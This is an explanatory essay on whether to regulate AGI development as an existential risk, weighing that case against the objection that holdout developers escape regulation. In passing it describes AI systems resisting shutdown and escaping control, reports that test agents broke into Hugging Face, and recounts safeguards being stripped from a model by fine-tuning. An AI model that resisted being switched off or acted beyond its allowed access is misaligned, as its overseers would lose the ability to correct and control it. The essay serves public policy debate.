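# The case for regulating AI as an existential threat, and the objection that regulation cannot reach the most dangerous developers

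## What the dispute is about

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some researchers and public figures fear that such a system could kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. They argue that governments must regulate how developers build AGI, because nobody could undo such a disaster and companies racing one another will not guard against it on their own.

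Critics of regulation often accept that AI is dangerous but doubt that regulation would prevent the harm. Rules constrain only the developers who obey them, and those with the worst intentions or the poorest judgement may work in secret, abroad or for a government. Slowing down everyone else could leave these developers in the lead.

Regulation can be worthwhile even if some people disobey it, as speed limits are, but disobedience may be more dangerous with AGI. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) argued in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the proposals at the time, that a plan must explain how most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, will be safe, or how someone will stop the rest from doing considerable harm. Much of the dispute is about whether regulation that some developers escape can meet this standard, and whether the standard is the right one.

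### The terms

*Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building AGI, gives two reasons why “human level” is a poor measure. People differ enormously at any given mental task, so there is no single human level. Intelligence also has many dimensions, and a machine can surpass people on some while trailing them on others. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts and based on evidence published before December 2025, describes leading systems that answer expert-level science questions but struggle to count the objects in a picture. *Keep the Future Human* reserves the term “full” AGI for a system that matches top human experts at essentially every mental task, which no living person does. Most writers use the looser definition given at the start.

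A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every domain. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines it differently, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the treaty relies on counting computation instead.

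An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second part of this definition includes a future in which people survive but never again decide anything important for themselves. Sotala and Yampolskiy distinguish existential risk from catastrophic risk, for which ten million deaths are enough. One route to either is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it.

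The treaty's drafters want to count the computation used in training. An AI model contains a large set of numbers, called weights, which represent how strongly the nodes of an artificial network connect. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes training as the repeated updating of those numbers to improve the model's output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For large models, the total has 25 digits or more. A regulator can use this measure before a model exists, because a developer can calculate it in advance from the number of chips and the length of the training run.

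A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a rule applies. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) gives two examples: 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, and 10²⁶ in a 2023 US executive order that is no longer in force. The draft treaty's threshold is lower, at 10²⁴. But training compute is becoming a weaker guide to what a model can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains have come increasingly from work after the initial training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A later revision of *Keep the Future Human* estimates that OpenAI's o3 model spent 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle in a reasoning test. At that rate, 100 to 1,000 puzzles take as much computation as the largest training run the draft treaty would permit.

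An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained weights, so anyone can copy, run and alter it. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so there cannot be many frontier developers.

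"Frontier" has rival definitions too. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several, including capability relative to the best existing models, capability combined with danger to public safety, and combinations that include model size and FLOP; one camp dismisses the term as hype. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) uses the relative definition, under which a frontier model matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its day. A model therefore leaves the category once rivals have moved far enough ahead, even if its own capabilities have not changed.

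A covered developer is one that a given rule binds in law and in practice. A holdout is a developer or state that the rule does not bind, because it refuses to comply, hides, or is outside the jurisdiction. Critics worry about displacement, which is a rise in the risk from holdouts caused by restraining covered developers.

### What “malevolent” means

"Malevolent AGI" can mean an AGI built to do harm, an AGI in the hands of someone who means harm, or an AGI that bears nobody ill will but pursues goals that its developer did not intend and that conflict with human survival. Writers switch between these senses. *Understanding Artificial Intelligence* (Mohit Kaushal and Scott Nolan, Brookings, 2015) warns of a "malevolent, superhuman AI" just after describing an AI whose goals merely differ from ours. The switch matters partly because each sense points to a different developer.

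Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, classified the ways an AI could become dangerous by cause (on purpose, by mistake, through its environment, or by changing itself) and by whether the danger arises before or after deployment. He considered deliberate design the worst case, because someone who wants a harmful system can also build in every other kind of fault. He also noted that sceptics who regard the dangers of AI as engineering accidents have no answer to someone who intends harm. The paper does not estimate how likely anyone is to build such a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has separate sections on malicious use and malfunctions, but none on AGI built to do harm.

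Even identifying the malicious builder takes judgement. Yampolskiy counted military robots and cyber weapons among purposely dangerous systems, but he did not settle what separates a malevolent AI from a weapon that is just more effective. Two societies with opposed values might each build a system that works as intended and call the other's malevolent.

Someone who means harm does not need to train a model. They can instruct, hack or steal an existing one. The developer to worry about is then the one who carelessly let them have it, which may be a respectable company with no harmful purpose. Open-weight release is the clearest example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that developers cannot recall published weights, and that users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody monitors it. It also says that open-weight models benefit research and commerce,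 particularly for people with fewer resources. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of these models as a shared international concern because the risks cross borders once the weights are released.

The remaining kind of developer is capable, intends no harm and may guard its models well, but builds a powerful system whose goals are slightly wrong. Sotala and Yampolskiy explain why a slight error could be enough to endanger people. Extra resources and continued existence help with nearly any goal, so a powerful system that is indifferent to people has reason to take what they need and to resist being switched off. McGinnis (2010), in *Accelerating AI*, also considered indifference a greater problem than malevolence but easier to cure. Sotala and Yampolskiy were less hopeful, because moral philosophers have found no satisfactory formal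 statement of human values to build into a machine. Before the incidents of summer 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape control in this way, though they were improving in relevant areas.

One of Yampolskiy's examples shows how little may separate these developers. A hacker changes a plus to a minus in the formula for success of a system meant to cure cancer, and the system tries to cause as many cancers as it can. A malicious builder could have written the same minus sign on purpose, or a tired programmer could have typed it by accident. The harm to patients would be the same, but a law meant to prevent it would have to reach a different person in each case. A law that frightens the programmer into checking her work may not stop the hacker or the malicious builder.

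### Rules on use and rules on development

Rules on use govern what a hospital, bank or employer may do with an AI system, while rules on development govern what a developer may train and on what conditions. Scherer, in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, distinguished calls to regulate the development of AI from calls to restrict its operation. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, noted that policymakers were increasingly looking beyond particular applications to the technology itself.

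The critics object mainly to rules on development. Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, accepts that regulating domestic use is broadly feasible and already under way. Use tends to be visible to outsiders. If a bank uses AI to refuse loans, its customers can complain and a court can reach its premises. But a training run may take place in a data centre in another country, and few outsiders need know about it.

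But rules on use are not enough for people who fear extinction. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that laws on applications would extend to basic research on AGI, and an AGI could escape control before its developer had sold it to anyone. Some proposals fall between rules on use and rules on development. The *Singapore Consensus* lists among its priorities tests for worst-case misuse before a model's release, and ways for outside authorities to learn when a system used only inside a company crosses a regulatory threshold. In this dispute, such duties count as rules on development because they fall on the developer.

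Rules on development come in several strengths:

- A disclosure rule makes a developer tell the government or the public what it is building and how it manages the danger.
- An audit rule lets outsiders check those statements against the developer's models and records.
- A licence makes the developer wait for permission, which a regulator can refuse.
- A cap forbids training runs above a fixed amount of compute, however careful the developer.
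- A ban forbids a whole kind of system or research.

Most existing practice is at the mild end. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Such efforts were still largely voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though a few legal regimes had begun to require some of them. Proposals have gone much further, and some are not new. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe what amounts to a licensing scheme from the legal scholar Richard Posner, under which a federal board would review research in dangerous fields and forbid any project that posed an undue risk to human survival. The draft treaty combines a cap with a ban. It prohibits training above 10²⁴ FLOP and presumes that anyone who breaks its limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

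The objection is stronger against stricter rules. If a government requires AI companies to disclose information, it can learn something useful from the five it knows about even if a sixth discloses nothing. But a ban that binds only those five may fail at its sole purpose, because the sixth can carry on.

### From the journals to the White House

*Regulation and AI Risk*, an entry on the web forum LessWrong by Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell, traces the debate to a 1997 paper. The main academic exchange ran from about 2010 to 2015, starting with McGinnis's essay, continuing with Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, and ending with the Brookings commentary and Scherer's article. For most of that time the debate was confined to specialists, and Sotala and Yampolskiy thought AGI regulation unlikely in the near future. Policymakers took up the AI race in earnest after 2022. Abiri (2025), in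 *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, dates the spread of the belief that dropping safety oversight brings security from that year. Open letters in 2023 brought the fear of extinction to a wide public, the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and by late 2025 hundreds of public figures had called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The dispute became part of current politics in 2026. Koonin's paper appeared in June. In July, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argued against an international agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, and OpenAI disclosed that its own test agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September.

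## The case for regulation on grounds of existential risk

Supporters of regulation disagree about how much governments should do, but most of them rely on the same argument. It has four premises:

1. Someone may build an AGI, and later a superintelligence.
2. Such a system could cause a catastrophe that nobody can reverse, either by killing everyone or by taking control away from people for good.
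3. Developers left alone will accept more of this risk than the rest of humanity would choose.
4. Governments can reduce the risk at an acceptable cost.

The argument can hold even if a catastrophe is unlikely. Cities enforce fire codes although most buildings never burn. But the argument depends on all four premises, and critics mainly dispute the last.

### How a catastrophe might happen

AI researchers expect very capable machines much sooner than they did ten years ago. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed them four times since 2016, most recently in December 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. One question asked when machines would have an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2061 in the first survey and 2042 in the latest, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026),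 a Hungarian news report. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap is a reason not to rely on either date. Still, few researchers rule out artificial general intelligence (AGI). Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, in which only 3.9% thought AGI impossible and 22.3% thought it already existed.

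Sotala and Yampolskiy describe two ways such machines could end up in charge. One is gradual. Businesses, armies and governments hand over more and more decisions because machines make them faster and more cheaply, until nobody could take the work back. This would not require any machine to rebel. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues call this process "gradual disempowerment". In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, they suggest that many parts of society might each drift away from human influence.

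The other way is sudden and begins when AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy explain why people might get little warning. If a project still needs humans for half of its work, even infinitely fast machines can only double its speed. If it needs humans for 1% of the work, machines can make it up to 100 times faster. Progress could look manageable for years and then accelerate sharply as machines take over the last human tasks.

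In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in September that AI companies were starting to see this kind of self-improvement. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face in July, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

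Even a very damaging botnet would fall far short of causing extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that even a disaster that killed billions would leave survivors, so an argument that AI could cause extinction must also explain what would kill the rest. Supporters can answer that a permanent loss of control is an existential catastrophe too, and that people may be unable to foresee how something more intelligent would defeat them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, though this does not show that the threat is probable.

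### Why markets and courts fall short

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn $100 billion by training a system that has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The shareholders can lose no more money than the company is worth, so their expected loss is $10 billion, a tenth of the profit. The expected loss to humanity is 83 million lives. The shareholders and staff would die too, so they have a personal reason to be careful. But someone who would accept a 1% chance of death in return for a fortune is also accepting it for about 8.3 billion other people, most of whom get no share of the money.

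Economists call such a cost to outsiders an externality, a standard reason for regulating polluters. Arbel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI. They accept that AI may bring enormous benefits, but warn that without guardrails a select few may collect them while everyone else bears the risk. They conclude that governments should take a precautionary approach to AI as a whole.

Amodei himself writes that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him about the incentives but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Amodei's own company is winning the race and preparing to go public. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks companies overstate the pressure from their rivals. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*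 reports him as saying that they could simply stop on their own. If he is right, competition is partly an excuse, but that hardly weakens the case for a law, since the companies have not stopped.

Liability discourages carelessness by making a company pay for the harm it causes, but it works badly when the harm exceeds the company's wealth. A company that would go bankrupt after a $1 trillion accident has nothing further to lose from a $100 trillion one. Courts could not award damages at all if everyone died, and they might be unable to enforce their orders if people survived under the control of machines. As a partial remedy, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a smaller accident could have been far worse, courts add punitive damages to reflect the larger disaster. This can only help if a smaller accident happens before the larger one.

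It may also be unclear whom to blame. Arbel and colleagues recount an experiment by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with a model that Meta had trained at an estimated cost of $5 million. When the researchers asked for help obtaining the 1918 influenza virus to release it, the model refused. They then spent about $200 on further training to remove its safeguards, and the model gave step-by-step advice. If someone had used that advice to start a pandemic, a court would have had to divide the blame among Meta, whoever removed the safeguards and whoever released the virus.

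Courts can sometimes forbid an activity before it does harm. According to a headline on the Bulgarian site Actualno, linked from its report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, a lawsuit seeks to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing AI. But a judge who granted such a request would have to decide how much risk is too much, and would in effect be regulating AI without a regulator's staff or technical knowledge.

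Amodei wants both liability and regulation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes his follow-up essay of November 2026, in which he says that liability is not enough to ensure safety, but also that obeying AI laws should not protect a company from being sued. He argues against relying on voluntary promises because a single company can endanger the public by breaking them, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. According to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), he compares AI with aviation and medicines, where governments make rules even though most companies behave safely.

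### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can cause a disaster even if they all mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained how this can happen when several people are each able to take, alone, an action that would affect everyone. Each person judges whether the action would do more good than harm, and some make mistakes. The most optimistic person then decides for all, even when everyone else has correctly judged that the action would be harmful.

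Suppose that ten companies could each build a system that is too dangerous to build. Each company studies the question carefully and independently, and has a 90% chance of recognising the danger. The chance that all ten recognise it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one company goes ahead. With twenty companies, that chance rises to 88%. But if nobody could build the system unless at least six of the ten companies judged it safe, the chance of it being built would fall to about 1 in 6,800.

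These figures hold only if the companies make their mistakes independently. But companies read the same research and hire from the same universities, so they will often be wrong together. If their judgements were always identical, the chance of disaster would be 10% under either arrangement. The benefit of deciding together therefore depends on how much the developers' judgements differ.

Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give weight to the group's judgement, for instance by voting or by letting one trusted body decide. A company could do so voluntarily, but the most optimistic company is the least likely to see the need. A licensing authority would impose a common decision on all companies. But it could introduce the opposite error if several agencies must approve a project and any of them can veto it. The most pessimistic agency would then decide for everyone,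 and people might never get a system that would have been safe and useful.

### What a small reduction in risk is worth

With 8.3 billion people alive, even a slight reduction in the probability of extinction would save many lives in expectation. If a law lowered that probability by 0.1 percentage points, from 5% to 4.9%, it would save an expected 8.3 million lives (8.3 billion × 0.001). The law would have a one in a thousand chance of saving everyone and would otherwise save nobody, because the catastrophe either would not have happened anyway or would happen despite the law.

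The same arithmetic applies to the harm a law could do. If a badly designed law raised the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss would be 8.3 million lives. A law could also cause deaths by delaying medical advances. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent a sixth of those deaths, a law that delayed the cures by one year would lead to 10 million deaths, more than the law in the example would prevent. Supporters may reply that extinction would also prevent all future births, which the figure of 8.3 million leaves out.

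Counting future people makes the argument far stronger, perhaps too strong. The economist James Broughel objects that such reasoning can justify almost anything, because even a tiny chance of a vast harm can outweigh any cost. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". If the future could hold 10 quadrillion people, then a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 10 million lives. Critics could claim that nearly any new technology creates a risk that small, and nobody could prove them wrong.

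The usual reply is that the estimates for AI are not tiny. Sotala and Yampolskiy compare AI with asteroids, which most people consider worth studying. A high estimate for asteroids is one civilisation-threatening impact every 100,000 years, or about a 0.1% chance in the next century. The typical researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk from AI at 10%. The comparison has limits, since astronomers can estimate the frequency of impacts from physical evidence and no such evidence exists for AGI. Studying asteroids also costs much less than restricting an industry.

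The benefit of regulation depends heavily on the size of the risk, even if only people now alive count. If the risk is 10%, a law that removes a hundredth of it saves 8.3 million expected lives. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and the best-known sceptic, puts the risk below 0.01%, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). On his estimate, the same law would save at most 8,300 expected lives, which might still justify some inexpensive rules, but hardly a worldwide ban.

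### What AI researchers believe

AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at any of six leading AI venues. It received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The main question about extinction has kept nearly the same wording over the years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the 2023 version, in which AI Impacts asked researchers how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Because the question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, someone who answers 10% may think extinction itself much less likely.

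The median answer rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the latest survey, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. The means are higher because a minority gave very large numbers. AI Impacts also asked other respondents two similar questions. Portfolio reports that across all three questions, 51% of the 1,489 respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The doubling of the median is less significant than it sounds, because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 2% of the respondents had said 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have been below 10%.

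Most researchers did not respond, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that in 2023, when the response rate was 15%, the group tried to prevent this by describing the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress and by paying participants. The strongest check was a separate look at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, so committed campaigners cannot have produced that result. According to Portfolio, researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less.

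The more serious weakness is that nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, and AI Impacts itself calls the answers rough estimates. They are most useful for disproving the claim that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously.

Researchers also disagree about what to do. When AI Impacts asked them in 2024 what pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. More of them worried about false information (83%) than about a powerful AI with the wrong goals (46%). In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, nearly four in ten wanted to slow the most advanced development, and 30.4% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports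 that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted since 2024, but the Cybernews sample was only 103, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

Well-known individuals disagree far more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists estimates from LeCun's figure to Yampolskiy's 99.9%, and warns that people mean different things by "doom". Sources also differ on the estimate of Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives it as 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* gives 50%. People inside the companies also disagree. The non-profit Palisade Research interviewed current and former staff, and SMARTmania reports that Irving put the chance of extinction at about half, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind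 said at least 10%. Palisade acknowledges that it found the interviewees through its own contacts and that the sample is unrepresentative.

Sceptics give several reasons for their low estimates. LeCun has long argued that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy collected similar objections before such models existed. Drew McDermott saw no good example of an algorithm that people could improve indefinitely, and Blay Whitby observed that the most intelligent people have not generally acquired the most authority. The economist Robin Hanson thought that AGI might make the economy double in months, but saw this mainly as an economic transition like the Industrial Revolution. More recently, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman cautioned in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians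 obsolete?* (2026) that recent results do not by themselves show that general intelligence is accelerating under its own power.

Whitby's observation offers little reassurance, because machines, unlike intelligent people, might multiply within hours or think thousands of times faster than their rulers. The doubts about runaway improvement are harder to dismiss, because the sudden route to catastrophe depends on an AI system designing its successor without human help, and nobody has yet seen one do so.

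### What supporters ask of governments

The early proposals relied on review boards. Posner's federal board is one example, although Posner thought dedicated work on AGI could wait while people gathered more information. Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox suggested in 2013 that boards should review AGI research much as university ethics boards review medical experiments, and should supervise dangerous projects, restrict their funding or ban them. In the same year Grant Wilson proposed an international treaty on emerging technologies that could cause a global catastrophe, under which experts would assess the threats and governments would have to oversee dangerous research. Universities already have people who can stop an experiment, but a private company training a model in its own data centre may not unless the law requires it.

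The first of the 2023 open letters, published in March, asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Amodei now says that a pause made little sense then, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones they had. A one-sentence statement in May called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. It made no specific request of governments, which probably made it easier for people who favored different policies to sign.

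The October 2025 statement went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. The signatories included Hinton and, as Andrea Miotti notes in the magazine Persuasion, political opponents such as Susan Rice and Steve Bannon.

Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for human control of advanced AI. In his June 2026 article, he argued that only an international ban on superintelligence would be enough, because nobody knows how to control a machine far more capable than people, and even if one scientist found a way, another company or country could build an unsafe system. He asked the United States to ban superintelligence at home, negotiate an agreement with other countries and use measures such as sanctions against anyone outside the agreement who tried to build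 it. In September, lawmakers in the British Parliament and the US Congress introduced bills to ban superintelligence.

Amodei asks for less in his September essay, which proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and governments would require this of every frontier developer. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such cooperation difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he acknowledged that laws take time and urged companies to cooperate voluntarily in the meantime. In June, he had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions moved far more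 slowly than AI models, which had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

The November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), sets out what he thinks a law should contain. Developers would have to assess the risks of the models they train or use internally, as well as those they sell. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors. The authorities could block the training or use of a model if its safeguards were no longer adequate for its abilities. That power would make the scheme a form of licensing, though a milder one than Posner's.

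Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Greg Casar, the congressman who introduced the American bill with Senator Bernie Sanders, replied that the law must ban any AI too powerful for humans to control. thezvi points out that the worry about authoritarian states applies only if America pauses and China does not. He supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that a law could specify them tightly enough to stop a company from gaming them.

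## The objection that rules bind only those who obey them

The fear that a pause would help authoritarian states is one form of an objection that people have raised for more than thirty years, since before any AI law existed. Some of them think a law would fail to stop the most dangerous developers, while others think it would help those developers.

### How the objection developed

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made an early version of this objection at a NASA-sponsored symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected machines of greater than human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He thought progress towards them would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, because each advance in automation gives whoever has it an economic, military or even artistic advantage. He argued that a law against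 such advances therefore "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

Vinge similarly argued that rules of conduct strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable than a machine without them, so competition would favour the dangerous version. If he was right, careful developers are at a disadvantage even where there are no AI laws. This is partly an argument for regulation, because a law requiring the same care of every competitor it could reach would remove some of that disadvantage.

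Bill Joy, the former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, wanted people to give up the technologies that could lead to AGI. McGinnis, a law professor, replied that no country would give up AI research alone, because armies depend on computing power. If the United States did so, rogue states would have more reason to pursue it. All countries would therefore have to stop together, and nobody could check that they had. Building a nuclear bomb takes a large industrial plant and relatively few technologies, whereas AGI might be reached by many routes, and a researcher could explore one in a garage. McGinnis concluded that it was impossible to regulate AI research "without empowering the worst nations on earth".

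McGinnis doubted that a country could enforce a ban even on its own residents. Joy had suggested that computer scientists swear something like a Hippocratic oath. McGinnis expected many scientists to refuse because they did not share Joy's fears, many governments to forbid their scientists to keep such an oath, and private industry to reward those who broke it. Even a scientist who wanted to keep the oath could hardly tell which discoveries would lead to dangerous AI decades later, and a legislator drafting a ban would face the same problem.

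McGinnis's garage example has held up worse than the rest of his argument, because leading AI systems now cost so much to develop. He himself limited his doubts about domestic enforcement to the technology that existed when he wrote.

In their Brookings commentary, Kaushal and Nolan were more concerned with private companies. They thought regulation worked best where officials know who the developers are and understand the work well enough to judge whether it complies. But AI developers looked much like other technology companies, and Kaushal and Nolan guessed that dozens of concealed projects already existed in 2015. They also argued that regulation might give teams that evade it "a net advantage", because teams that obey must spend time and money on compliance. They wrote that this is a very bad trade if the first AI to surpass humans ends up dominating the world.

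Scherer was more hopeful. According to Kaj_Sotala and colleagues, he argued that regulating AI might be possible because governments and large corporations were doing more and more of the research. A large corporation is easier to find than a few engineers, and it has more to lose.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter calling for a pause. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, called such pauses futile because governments were moving in the opposite direction. Also in March, the British government published a plan to speed up the growth of AI, and it had recently announced £900 million for research computing. American agencies had allocated $1.7 billion to AI research and development in 2022, about three times as much as in 2018.

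Thierer also described two ways restrictions could backfire. One is "innovation arbitrage", in which developers move to whichever country treats them best, a move that is easier when their product is code. The other is risk substitution, in which a measure against one danger exposes the same people to another. A country that froze its own AI might avoid an accident but be unable to defend itself against a hostile state's drones or cyberattacks.

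Nick Bostrom has suggested that preventing certain catastrophes might require worldwide surveillance. Thierer answered that no such system could cover every place where someone might do risky research, and that it could lead to repression as disastrous as the danger it was meant to prevent. This is a difficulty for supporters of regulation, and it would be greatest if anyone with a laptop could build an AGI. If the work needs a large data centre, inspectors can monitor the data centres without monitoring everyone else.

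Thierer does accept that lethal autonomous weapons may need some regulation in advance. He notes that drones, unlike code, are physical objects that officials can track.

### Koonin's three constraints

The most systematic version of the objection appears in a recent paper by Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy. He argues that under a worldwide limit on AI development, governments could not verify that others were complying and would have strong reasons to cheat, and that their citizens would not put up with the limit for long.

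Koonin argues that a government can oversee the AI developers within its borders but cannot limit what the rest of the world builds, because AI development leaves no trace comparable to that of a weapons programme. He says governments have contained nuclear weapons fairly well because enrichment plants are large, officials can monitor uranium supply chains, and instruments can detect a test from far away. Makers of biological weapons leave fewer traces, but they may have to order unusual DNA sequences, run large trials or vaccinate their own population before an attack. A data centre that trains AI models, however, resembles one that serves advertisements, and someone training a model with 70 billion parameters on rented computers would look from outside like someone forecasting the weather. The methods are also public, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds.

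Koonin says that training a large model differs from other computing only in degree, but a compute threshold is designed to measure that difference. His example is also much smaller than the largest models, the ones a cap would cover, so it does not show whether officials could spot a much larger training run.

Out of self-interest, states keep agreements only while the burden is small. Koonin compares agreements on AI to climate agreements, whose costs fall immediately on particular industries while the benefits are spread over everyone. He expects AI agreements to be even harder to sustain, because a state that held back would lose military strength as well as income. The temptation to cheat would grow as AI became more useful in war, so an agreement might hold at first but fail when it mattered most.

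Koonin also expects democracies to comply openly, while authoritarian states could decide in secret whether to comply at all. An agreement would then restrain the rivals of the states that worry him most. He is therefore arguing that regulation would do harm as well as fail.

This part of his argument depends on the first, because closed countries could not treat compliance as optional if inspectors could check what happened inside them. The comparison with climate is also weak, because a country that pollutes shares the damage with everyone else, while a government that lost control of an AGI might be among the first victims. That gives the government a selfish reason for caution, if it believes in the danger. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a similar argument by the researcher Carl Shulman, who thought AGI might be destabilising enough to make world leaders cooperate more than usual.

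A country that gave up AI development would lose better cancer diagnoses, faster drug discovery and higher crop yields, whereas citizens hardly notice when their country gives up nuclear weapons. Koonin therefore expects doctors, farmers, teachers and programmers to oppose a limit on AI, and doubts that any government could maintain one indefinitely. He does not think public hostility to AI would help much, because people mostly object to the energy it consumes and to how others use it in hiring or policing, and few object to their own country leading in AI.

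This argument works best against a ban on AI in general, which few supporters of regulation want. A ban on superintelligence would let hospitals keep the tools they already use to read scans. The argument is somewhat stronger if the greatest benefits, such as cures for most diseases, depend on systems close to the banned kind. Koonin's reading of public opinion may also be becoming outdated. The American and British bills to ban superintelligence came three months after his paper, though introducing a bill is much easier than keeping a law in force for decades.

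### What the objection has to show

The simplest form of the objection is that lawbreakers ignore laws. Murderers ignore the law too, but nobody concludes that murder should be legal. A law against murder deters some people, lets the police stop others before they kill, and keeps many killers from killing again.

A law on AI could also work through people other than the offender. Someone who wants to train a forbidden model needs chips, electricity, engineers and probably a bank. He may not care about the law, but his suppliers may, and they can refuse to deal with him or report him.

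An imperfect law is much less reassuring against malevolent AGI than against murder, because a society survives the murders it fails to prevent but might not survive one such system. The law can still be useful if it reduces the number of people who try to build one, since that lowers the chance that any of them succeeds.

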